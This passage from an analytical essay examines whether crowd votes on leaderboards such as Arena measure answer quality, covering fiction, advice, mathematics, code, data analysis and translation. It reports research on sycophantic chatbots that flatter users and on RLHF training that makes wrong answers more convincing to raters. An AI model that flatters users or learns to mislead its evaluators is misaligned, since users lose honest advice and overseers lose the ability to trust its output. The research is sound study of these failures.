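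The experts were not necessarily right. They had trained in similar programmes and were judging their colleagues' work, so a shared style may have favoured the human passages, although their later preference for the machine suggests that this wasn't the only reason. People who read novels for pleasure also needn't share the tastes of a creative-writing programme. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that readers fall into two main types, one of them made up largely of lay readers who value readable prose and a rich vocabulary. It uses this difference to explain why earlier studies of machine-written fiction reached opposite conclusions.

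These experiments mostly compared people with machines, whereas Arena compares machines with each other. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) is closer to Arena's setup. Experts tended to prefer the passage that a language model had scored as more novel, and a comparison with crowd votes on pairs of machine-written texts suggested that the crowd's taste differs from the experts'. The applicant and the employer could therefore prefer different versions of the cover letter, and votes from thousands of other applicants wouldn't reveal this.

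### What a checklist leaves out

An evaluator might try to avoid deciding whose taste counts by listing what makes prose good and checking for it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's preferences such a list can capture. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made for their own reasons, including upvotes on Reddit stories, literary prizes and decisions to accept code.

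For each kind of judgement, the researchers used up to three kinds of model to try to predict which texts people had favoured. The first used only fixed checks that a program can run, such as whether a story's verbs become denser as the action rises. The second added written criteria scored by a language model, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. The third, which they call the full model, also learned directly from the texts and people's choices, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had put into words.

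They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a favoured text above one that people did not favour, so 0.5 is chance. For story upvotes, the fixed checks scored 0.609, the stated criteria brought this to 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The full model therefore gained 0.292 over chance, and the stated criteria and checks together account for 0.165 of that, or 57%. The remaining 43% is preference that the full model could learn but the criteria could not express. The same calculation for some other judgements gives:

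| What people chose | Fixed checks | Added by stated criteria | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories to upvote | 37% | 19% | 43% |
| Reddit jokes to upvote | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Programming answers to accept | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Mathematics answers to accept | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| News stories for the homepage | 60% | 36% | 5% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) Across all tasks, fixed checks recovered between 13% and 80% of what the full model could predict. Jokes were easier to explain than stories, which surprised the researchers. When two people examined texts that the full model rated highly and the checks did not, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can recognise these qualities, but they are hard to define precisely enough for a model to score.

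The 43% for stories may be too high, because the full model's score can also reflect factors that have little to do with quality, such as a story's length. When Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of 70 such factors, the score fell to 0.737, which would still leave a substantial share, about 30%, unexplained by the criteria. That correction may go too far, since a longer story can be better partly because it is longer.

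On expert lists of the best very short stories, the stated criteria did as well as the full model, which seems to show the reverse. But the criteria scored 0.605 and the full model 0.593, so neither could predict most of what the editors chose. Their similar scores therefore don't show that editors' taste can be reduced to a checklist.

This is good evidence that a checklist for fiction misses much of what a crowd of readers responds to. Votes can capture what it misses, because voters don't have to explain their choices. The evidence is indirect, since Reddit's readers were upvoting stories by other people rather than choosing between two models' answers. Spangher and colleagues also don't claim that the leftover share is unspoken knowledge of good writing. It could include fashions shared by a particular community. That distinction doesn't matter for the poem above the desk, but it does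 for the cover letter, because the employer may belong to a different community.

### Agreeable advice

People can enjoy reading advice, but they find out whether it was good only after they follow it. A model giving advice can also easily please users by telling them they are right. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts warrant, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it in April 2025.

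In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, 11 language models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

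The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an answer that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. In both, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher. Those who received sycophantic answers were also more convinced that they had been right, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reaches the same conclusion.

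This directly challenges the use of ratings to measure good advice, but the experiments measured people's intentions rather than their actions. Also, in the imagined conflicts, one group read that they were right and the other that they were wrong, so part of the 28% may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, isolated the effect of flattery by adding a neutral chatbot that took no side. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than a conversation with the neutral one did. So the harm from flattery alone, at least after one conversation, may be smaller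 than Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest.

Another of their experiments closely resembles a vote. Each of 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged the user's views. They then chose the version they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone who saw only the choices would have missed this difference and might have concluded that the sycophantic version was the best adviser.

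Replacing lay voters with experts doesn't fully solve this problem. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked models' advice above the top-voted Reddit replies, and ranked GPT-4o above the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts may have been better than lay voters at spotting bad advice, but they also judged the advice before anyone had tried it.

### After people follow the advice

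Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with one of the three versions or had none. Those with the sycophantic version rated the conversations as more helpful, felt better straight afterwards and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. But the researchers found no lasting benefit to match the higher helpfulness ratings. By the end, these participants' emotional well-being was no different from that of people who had used the other versions. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers had chosen topics where validation could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday advice probably does less harm.

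A larger trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether taking a model's advice makes people better off (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In the trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. But their well-being was no better than the control group's at that point, and it had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

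People who said they had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The difference was just as large when the advice was about a hobby, so it is weak evidence that the advice solved anyone's problem. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better anyway.

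The trial doesn't establish that the advice was useless. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show how people would have fared without one. The main outcome was a broad score built from questionnaires on things like mood, anxiety and depression, and advice could fix a sore knee or improve a CV without changing that score. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. It does show that people act on a model's advice often enough for its quality to matter, and that acting on it is poor evidence that it worked.

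People's opinions of a model may also change as they use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk about relationships every day for five days with a model that either drew on personal information or did not. Participants' ratings of the model's usefulness and competence depended more on repeated use than on whether it had that information. A vote after one conversation would miss these changes. Voters can probably still reject advice with obvious flaws, even if they cannot tell which of two plausible suggestions will work. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

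### Support as well as correction

People who chose the agreeable chatbot may have had good reason to. Someone whose father has just died may ask whether she should have visited him more often, and she doesn't need an accurate assessment of her visits. If she wanted comfort and got it, the answer was useful in the sense used here, because it helped her do what she was trying to do. Cheng and colleagues accept that endorsing what someone did is not always harmful and that the ideal response varies with the person, the context and the culture.

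Ibrahim and colleagues' data partly support this defence. After discussing a personal problem, people said that the sycophantic version gave them more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths than the neutral one, and about as much practical information. But they could judge only how informative the advice seemed. When the researchers analysed the advice from the three-week experiment, they found that the sycophantic version's suggestions were more self-focused and showed less concern for other people. It is also unclear how many people had come for comfort, since respondents to a separate survey wanted emotional support much more from friends and family than from a chatbot.

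A model can also be kind without agreeing. It can tell the grieving daughter that her regret is natural, and it can tell a man who shouted at his sister that he sounds exhausted and should still apologise. The experiments provide little evidence of how people would receive answers that are kind but don't agree with them. To make the neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language, so it offered less warmth as well as less agreement. The challenging version was designed to question people's views, not to console them. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic version may have wanted to hear that they were right, or they may have chosen it because it was the only kind one of the three.

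## Mathematics, code and data analysis

A calculation or program can be wrong even if every reader likes it, and people can often check whether it is correct without using preference ratings. Mathematics and programming therefore allow a direct test of the second premise, that raters can perceive what makes an answer good.

### How often voters choose the right answer

Jung and colleagues ran this test on Arena's votes from April to July 2025. They started with the 8,035 prompts in the mathematics category and used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to select the 2,773 that had a definite answer. They then used GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to grade whether each of the two competing answers was right. They analyzed the 2,143 prompts on which the two graders agreed.

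Both answers were right for 67% of these prompts, exactly one was right for 23%, and both were wrong for about 10%. When exactly one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. With about 490 such cases, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, so voters clearly did better than chance. Some of the other 26% may have been ties rather than votes for the wrong answer. Jung and colleagues noticed that voters made mistakes on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Many of these can be checked with a calculator, so some voters probably could have found the error but didn't look.

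When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. This can be reasonable, because one correct solution can be much easier to follow than another. To see what voters were responding to, the researchers had GPT-5.2 tag each answer for six style traits. Half of the winning answers were concise and 48% elaborated beyond the minimum, so voters did not all want the same thing. These votes may well reflect usefulness to some extent, but a vote for the clearer of two correct answers counts the same as a vote for the only correct one.

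Even so, votes and accuracy were fairly well aligned, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The model minimax-m1 ranked first in the mathematics votes, 19th across all topics and fourth for accuracy in mathematics.

All these figures depend on the two graders, which had no answer key. If both graders sometimes made the same mistake at random, the figures would understate voters' accuracy. Suppose that in one in ten of the cases graded as having a single right answer, both answers were right and voters split evenly between them. Voters would then have picked the right answer in about 77% of the remaining cases. Other errors would overstate voters' accuracy. For example, a persuasive wrong solution might fool both graders and the voter, so that a bad vote counts as a good one. The researchers also dropped the 630 prompts on which the graders disagreed. These were probably harder than average, so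 74% may be too high for difficult mathematics. Having mathematicians regrade a sample would help show how large these errors are.

### How the more accurate model can lose

Suppose model A is right on 90% of problems and model B on 80%, and their errors are independent. Voters pick the right answer 74% of the time when only one is right. In all other cases accuracy can't separate the models, and B wins 55% of the votes because people like its style. Ignoring ties, A's votes are as follows:

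| Which answers are right | Share of problems | A's share of these votes | Votes for A, out of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 18% | 74% | 13.3% |
| Only B's | 8% | 26% | 2.1% |
| Both or neither | 74% | 45% | 33.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7% |

A makes half as many mistakes as B and still loses, by about 9 points on Arena's scale. The reason is easier to see in a formula. Let a and b be the two models' accuracies, v the share of cases with one right answer in which voters find it, r the share of problems where both or neither are right, and s the share of votes that B wins on those problems. Then

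A's share of votes = ½ + (a − b)(v − ½) − r(s − ½)

A gains 0.10 × 0.24, or 2.4 percentage points, from its extra accuracy, while B gains 0.74 × 0.05, or 3.7 points, from its style. To tie, A would need voters who identify the right answer 87% of the time. Even if they always identified it, A would get only 51.3% of the votes.

Real models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the assumption that their errors are independent is wrong. Correlated errors lower A's share of the votes. If B were right only on problems that A also got right, A's advantage from accuracy would still be 2.4 points, but style would decide 90% of the votes and A's share would fall to 47.9%.

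Ties help A. In the Arena data, 44% of votes on two right answers had no winner. If 44% of the votes decided by style in this example also had no winner, A would get 50.5% of the votes with a winner. B would then have to win about 56% of the style votes to match A, instead of 53%. So whether the more accurate model wins depends on how strongly voters prefer the other model's style, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

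Style influences the ratings even more, relative to correctness, as models improve. If A is right on 98% of problems and B on 96%, A still makes half as many mistakes, but this now adds only about half a percentage point to its share of the votes. Without ties, B could cancel that advantage by winning 50.5% of the remaining votes. The difference between a 2% and a 4% error rate may matter much more than that to someone who asks a model to do thousands of calculations.

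### Adjusting for length and layout

Arena's adjustment for length and layout works through extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, headers, bold type or lists. For length, it is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled to be comparable with the other features. The same gap in length therefore counts for more between short answers. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Each γ measures how strongly a feature sways votes. A computer can estimate the γs and the models' scores together because the gap in length between the same two models varies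 from prompt to prompt.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three layout features. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one unit longer beats an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. The layout features had larger coefficients when LMSYS left length out of the formula (0.111 for lists), so much of their apparent effect came from longer answers having more of them.

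The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 6th to 11th in the ranking and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the top model stayed first.

In the example above, suppose B's whole advantage in style comes from length and layout, and the adjustment removes it completely. A's share rises to 52.4%, and A, the more accurate model, correctly ranks first by 17 points. If voters had also recognised every right answer, A would have got 55% and led by 35 points. The adjusted lead is only about half that because voters overlooked errors in answers of any length.

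Adding more style terms to the formula cannot recover that half, because a voter who misses a wrong square root in a long answer may also miss it in a short one. If voters chose at random whenever only one answer was right, A and B would have equal adjusted scores regardless of their accuracy. Adding a term for correctness would separate them, but the score would then no longer come from votes alone.

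The adjustment can also remove some of voters' preference for better answers. A solution that shows its steps is longer, and working through those steps may have made it correct. LMSYS acknowledges that its observational analysis can't fully separate a taste for length from a preference for better answers, which are often longer. An experiment could separate the two by showing voters longer and shorter versions of the same solution.

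Style also includes features that the formula does not yet include. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after newer models had become more expressive. Arena notes that this extension is also observational, and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

### Code that voters can run

Voters can learn much more about code by running it. A program that reads well may crash, and a small edit can completely change what it does. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a voting site that runs both models' programs and lets people try the results before they vote. In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery website. Both answers look reasonable as code, and it is hard to tell which is better. When they run, one produces a working, attractive grid of pictures, and the other's result is worse.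 The site shows the two results only when both are ready, so people can't favour a model for being faster.

The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had run. They then asked language models to predict these votes. Most models predicted the votes better when they also received the results of running the code, such as screenshots. This suggests that the results influenced voters in ways that were hard to infer from the code alone. The finding is only indirect evidence that running the code made the votes more accurate. A direct test would collect votes on the same pairs of programs with and without running them, and compare both sets with an independent check.

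Running a program mainly exposes faults that show up quickly. Someone who tries a theatre's booking page will notice a button that does nothing, but probably won't notice that two customers can book the same seat at the same moment, or that a stranger can download the customer list. The last two faults matter more to the theatre than how the page looks, and finding them takes a deliberate test or a careful reading of the code.

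Automated tests miss things too, so a disagreement between votes and tests doesn't prove the voters wrong. For example, if a programmer asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop, a recursive function may pass every test even though it isn't what she asked for. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote automatic checks for 30 instructions of this kind, such as those on line length, documentation and error handling. They applied these checks to 31 models, along with ordinary tests of whether the code works. The two measures combined matched the models' coding scores on Arena better than either did alone.

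That is a correlation across models, so it doesn't establish that voters look for these details. It does make it plausible that votes on code reflect something real that standard tests leave out. It may also help explain why, as Zhong and colleagues report, rankings from Copilot Arena have a weak or even negative correlation with scores on popular coding tests. Missed bugs could produce the same pattern, though, and the correlation can't tell the two explanations apart. (Whether programmers get more done with the code they prefer is a further question, which requires measuring their work.)

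### Good charts and bad statistics

Data analysis combines both difficulties, because the user sees a polished report and the errors may lie in the method behind it. In *DSArena*, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on reports about data they had uploaded themselves. The reports average 13 pages and the analyses ten figures. After accounting for which models were competing and for eight other features, such as running time and number of words, one standard deviation more figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68. That would turn an even contest into a 63% chance of winning. More words had no clear effect of their own.

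More figures can mean a more thorough analysis, so this finding alone doesn't show that voters were choosing badly. Pairs in which the report with the better figures was the less correct one are more revealing. Three language models judged 500 pairs and agreed that 37 were of this kind. The human voters chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of them, while the three models chose it in 68% to 78%.

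In one of these comparisons, the task was a survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death or relapse. Some people leave such a study before the event happens, and a sound method has to account for their incomplete records. All three models preferred the report from GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of them explained that it handled these records properly and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the groups were the same. A reader of a report that made this mistake might conclude that two drugs work equally well when the study was too small to tell. The user voted for the other report, which had better charts.

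The result fits the idea that voters can't easily see statistical errors, but 37 cases are too few to give a precise number. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 57%, so voters may have been indifferent to correctness rather than drawn to the wrong report. The comparison with the models is also partly circular, because the same three models decided which report was more correct and then which was better. No statistician checked their judgement. Some users may also have had good reason to value charts because they needed them for a presentation.

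Many voters believed they were judging accuracy. They cited a more accurate report in 48.5% of the votes with a stated reason, second only to a more complete report, at 60.9%. These reasons show what voters were trying to judge, but an independent check is needed to tell whether they judged it correctly.

### Training a model on human approval

Companies also train models on human judgements, and this could make hidden errors more common. A model that earns a reward whenever people approve of its answer can improve by being right more often, or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.)

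Researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs. People then judged whether the results were correct, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after the training. They had three minutes to judge an argument, with the text at hand, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

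After training, human approval rose much more than correctness, which barely changed. In a version of the reading task where the reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. As a stand-in for human judgement, programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, since raters mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. One faulty program written after training passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The programs also became harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

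Later work has weakened the conclusion about training. In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reported serious problems in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the code cut the texts so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the texts. The trained model therefore had almost no way to become more accurate, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

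Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes with the full texts and a newer model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full texts. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were deliberate because real raters often can't check everything. That is a reasonable way to model a hurried rater, but a poor reason to hide the text from the model that has to answer. The original paper did not mention either limit.

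The re-examination covered only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the human judgements. It found that the code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but it did not rerun the training. The best reading is that training on approval can make errors more convincing when the model has little chance to learn the right answer. How often this happens in ordinary training is unknown.

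The problems in the training code don't affect the experiment's findings about the raters. Even before this training, they accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers about texts and 30% of the wrong programs, although they had relevant experience and earned more for correct judgements. However, they judged one answer at a time, under a time limit. Voters on Arena see two answers and have no time limit. If the two answers end in different numbers, at least one must be wrong, so an attentive voter has a reason to check, but this doesn't help when both models make the same mistake.

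## Translation

Voters usually ask for a translation because they can't read the original, so they can't check the translation against it, whereas they can check a sum by redoing it or a program by running it.

Researchers have long judged translations on *adequacy*, which is how far they keep the meaning of the source, and *fluency*, which is how well they read in the target language. Someone who knows only the target language can judge fluency directly but can only guess at adequacy. In *Translation in the Hands of Many*, Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) note that many users don't know one of the two languages, and which one depends on what they are doing. Someone reading a foreign news site doesn't know the source language, while someone writing to a foreign landlord doesn't know the target language and so can't judge even the fluency of the letter.

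Savoldi and colleagues also cite research in which fluent output gave users a false impression of reliability. Some people check a translation by having a machine translate it back into their own language, but researchers disagree about how sound this method is. The second translation can introduce a new error or hide one in the first.

### Counting errors by severity

Experts who can read both languages have a more careful method than picking the better text. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, they mark every error in a translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a penalty, so lower scores are better. The usual weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), a group at Google:

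| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A segment too garbled to mark | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A segment is usually a sentence or a paragraph. A major error changes the meaning or is a real grammatical mistake, and a minor error is a smaller imperfection. A punctuation mistake can also be a major error, such as dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma".

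Suppose a German clinic sends a patient this message: "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten erst nach dem Essen ein und rufen Sie uns an, wenn Ihnen schwindlig wird." It tells her to take the tablets only after eating, and to call if she feels dizzy. She reads no German, and two models offer her these translations:

- Model A: "Take the tablets before meals and call us if you feel dizzy."
- Model B: "Take the tablets only after the eating and call to us if it becomes dizzy to you."

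Model A's English is faultless, but "before meals" reverses the instruction, a major error that adds 5 penalty points. Model B's translation has three clumsy phrases, each a minor error, for a total of 3. An expert using MQM therefore prefers B. The patient would too if she knew what the clinic had written, but if she goes by how the English reads, she will vote for A.

The two translations contradict each other, so she knows that at least one is wrong, but her only clue to which is fluency. It leads her to the wrong answer here, though it is a reasonable clue in general, since a system that writes bad English often misreads German too.

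The weights are also a convention rather than a measure of harm. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. If B had made two more minor errors, the two translations would have tied at 5, even though the patient could learn when to take her tablets only from B. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level for dangerous mistakes, which Freitag and colleagues left out because what counts as critical depends on the situation.

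### How much of the error a reader can see

The annotations that Freitag and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how much a reader misses without the source. Accuracy errors, which are failures of adequacy, are the hardest kind to see without it, though readers can still spot some, such as untranslated words or nonsense. In machine translations of news from 2020, accuracy errors made up 62% of all penalty points from English to German and 70% from Chinese to English. Fluency errors made up only 13% and 11%, and the rest concerned style, terminology and local conventions, such as the format of names.

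This matters because fluency is only a rough guide to a system's accuracy. The rank correlation between fluency errors and accuracy errors is 0.79 for the seven English–German systems and 0.55 for the eight Chinese–English systems. eTranslation, the most fluent English–German system, ranked fourth for accuracy, and VolcTrans, the most accurate Chinese–English system, ranked fifth for fluency. With so few systems, these correlations are imprecise. They suggest that readers who don't see the source text could tell good systems from bad ones but would often rank the good ones in the wrong order.

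### Crowdworkers and professionals in 2020

Freitag and colleagues collected the annotations to find out whether the field had been relying on the wrong judges. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has many systems translate the same texts and asks people to judge the results. In 2020 its judges scored each segment from 0 to 100. The Chinese-to-English judges were 115 crowdworkers, who compared each translation with a human one without seeing the Chinese source. For English to German, about 100 researchers and translators judged the translations against the English source.

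The Google group took ten sets of translations for each language pair, including two or three by humans, and had them judged again in three ways. Crowdworkers rated each segment from 0 to 6 with the source beside it, six professional translators did the same, and six other professionals marked errors with MQM. Each professional group gave every segment three ratings. All the raters were native speakers of the target language.

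These are the ranks of five of the ten Chinese–English translations:

| Translation | WMT crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The second human translation ranked last of nine in the WMT evaluation, but second of ten when professionals rated the translations using MQM. Its MQM penalty was 3.62 points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation. DiDi NLP's rank fell between WMT and MQM by nearly as much as the human translation's rose.

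WMT's crowdworkers lacked both the professionals' training and the Chinese text, and either could help explain the human translation's fall to ninth place. People who compare a translation with a single human version may mark it down for being worded differently, even if it is correct. Comparing the two groups that used the 0–6 scale is fairer, because both saw the source and answered the same question. The crowd ranked the human translation seventh and the professionals ranked it second, so the choice of rater mattered even when the format stayed the same.

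The crowdworkers ranked the human translation seventh, but this means little because they rated nearly everything as good and barely separated the translations. Their average ratings for all ten lay between 4.83 and 5.11, and the human translation got 5.03. They did much better in German, where their ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the MQM ranking, compared with 0.32 for Chinese. Even in German, the gap between their best and worst ratings was only a quarter as wide as the professionals' (0.46 points against 1.84). Crowdworkers can therefore sometimes judge translations well, but their performance varied greatly between these two language pairs.

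Access to the source didn't guarantee a good judgement either. One of the German human translations was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed the wording and sentence structure as much as they could. WMT's researchers and translators ranked it last of ten, while both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the source phrase by phrase. If so, crowd raters may mark down good translations for being less literal.

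The experiment shows that expertise changes which translation scores higher, but it doesn't test pairwise votes, because all these people scored one translation at a time. They might do better when they can compare two translations.

### Professionals who compare two translations

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) varied the rating format while keeping the same three raters for each translation. Eighteen professional translators who regularly used MQM judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three formats: ordinary MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a plain choice between two translations without marking errors. The plain choice is close to an Arena vote, except that raters could also say one translation was "much better".

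The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly:

| Format | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Plain choice between two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| MQM, two translations | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The professionals agreed with each other at least as well when they simply chose the better translation as when they used ordinary MQM, and Song and colleagues estimate that choosing cost about a third less. Agreement was low in every format, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

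The formats also gave nearly the same results for whole systems. All three produced the same winner in each of the five Chinese–English pairs. In German they agreed on four of five pairs, and in the fifth the plain choice favoured the other system by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Professionals called 16% to 19% of segments equal when making the plain choice, compared with about 7% under ordinary MQM. Song and colleagues think this suggests that a plain choice misses subtle differences. But in two Chinese–English pairs the plain choice gave a clear winner where ordinary MQM did not, and without an independent standard nobody can tell which format was right.

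Comparison also made the professionals more consistent. When two translations contain the same error, an annotator should mark it in both. The Chinese–English annotators marked shared errors the same way 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 67% of the time when they saw two together. An annotator who overlooks a mistake in one translation may notice it when comparing how the same phrase is translated in the other.

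Pairwise comparison is a sound way to judge translations when the judge can read both languages well. Song and colleagues suggest that it might also improve agreement among crowdworkers, but they didn't test any. Readers who don't have the source text might agree only because they are all comparing fluency.

How far this distorts a ranking depends on who votes. Suppose model A keeps the meaning better and model B writes more smoothly. Voters who read both languages choose A 80% of the time, and voters who go by fluency choose it 40% of the time. If a share b of the voters read both languages, then

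A's share of votes = 0.8b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.4 + 0.4b

A wins only if more than a quarter of the voters can read both languages. These numbers are invented. Arena's vote buttons don't record which languages a voter reads, so the votes alone don't show whether more than a quarter can read both.

### Who notices an error, and who acts on it

A misleading translation does harm when someone relies on it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this reliance with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages, each in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, they said whether the translation seemed correct, chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant, and rated their confidence.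 They then learned whether they had picked the right picture.

The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle contained errors. The researchers randomly gave each visitor one of three kinds:

- A fluency error that didn't affect the choice of picture. One message about a stringed instrument in a display case became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase."
- An adequacy error that didn't affect the choice.
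- An adequacy error that did. The Spanish "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" means that she stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matches a picture of a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which fits the other picture, a wall of sticky notes with handwritten words.

Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but neither kind of adequacy error. Visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice any errors, even the fluency errors, which other English speakers had detected when the researchers prepared the material.

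The choice of picture followed the same pattern. When the adequacy error mattered, visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish chose the wrong picture more often than with a correct translation, while highly proficient visitors did about as well as usual. The kind of error did not detectably affect people's confidence, so those who were misled had little sense that something was wrong.

The evidence is strongest for the 353 people with some Spanish, which helped them notice awkward English but did not protect them from a wrong meaning. Only 63 people had no Spanish and 36 were highly proficient, which leaves about 21 and 12 people for each kind of error. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect when it found that people with no Spanish noticed nothing and highly proficient people were never misled. The researchers also wrote or selected the errors themselves,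 and only a few points in a game were at stake. Still, the people with some Spanish matter most for votes, because people who know a little of a language may well feel able to judge a translation from it.

At the end, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after harmless fluency errors. The differences are small, and the last two averages are statistically indistinguishable. Visitors who read clumsy but harmless translations were thus no more willing to use the translator again than those it had sent to the wrong place, even though the misled visitors had just been told that they had chosen wrongly. In ordinary use, nobody tells people that a translation has misled them, so the patient with the tablets might never connect her stomach ache with the translation.

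These visitors rated one translation at a time, so the experiment doesn't directly test pairwise votes either. Some might have noticed the contradiction if they had seen a correct translation beside the misleading one. Xiao and colleagues found that misled people were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but without good Spanish, the comparison didn't help them.

### Human translators lose first place

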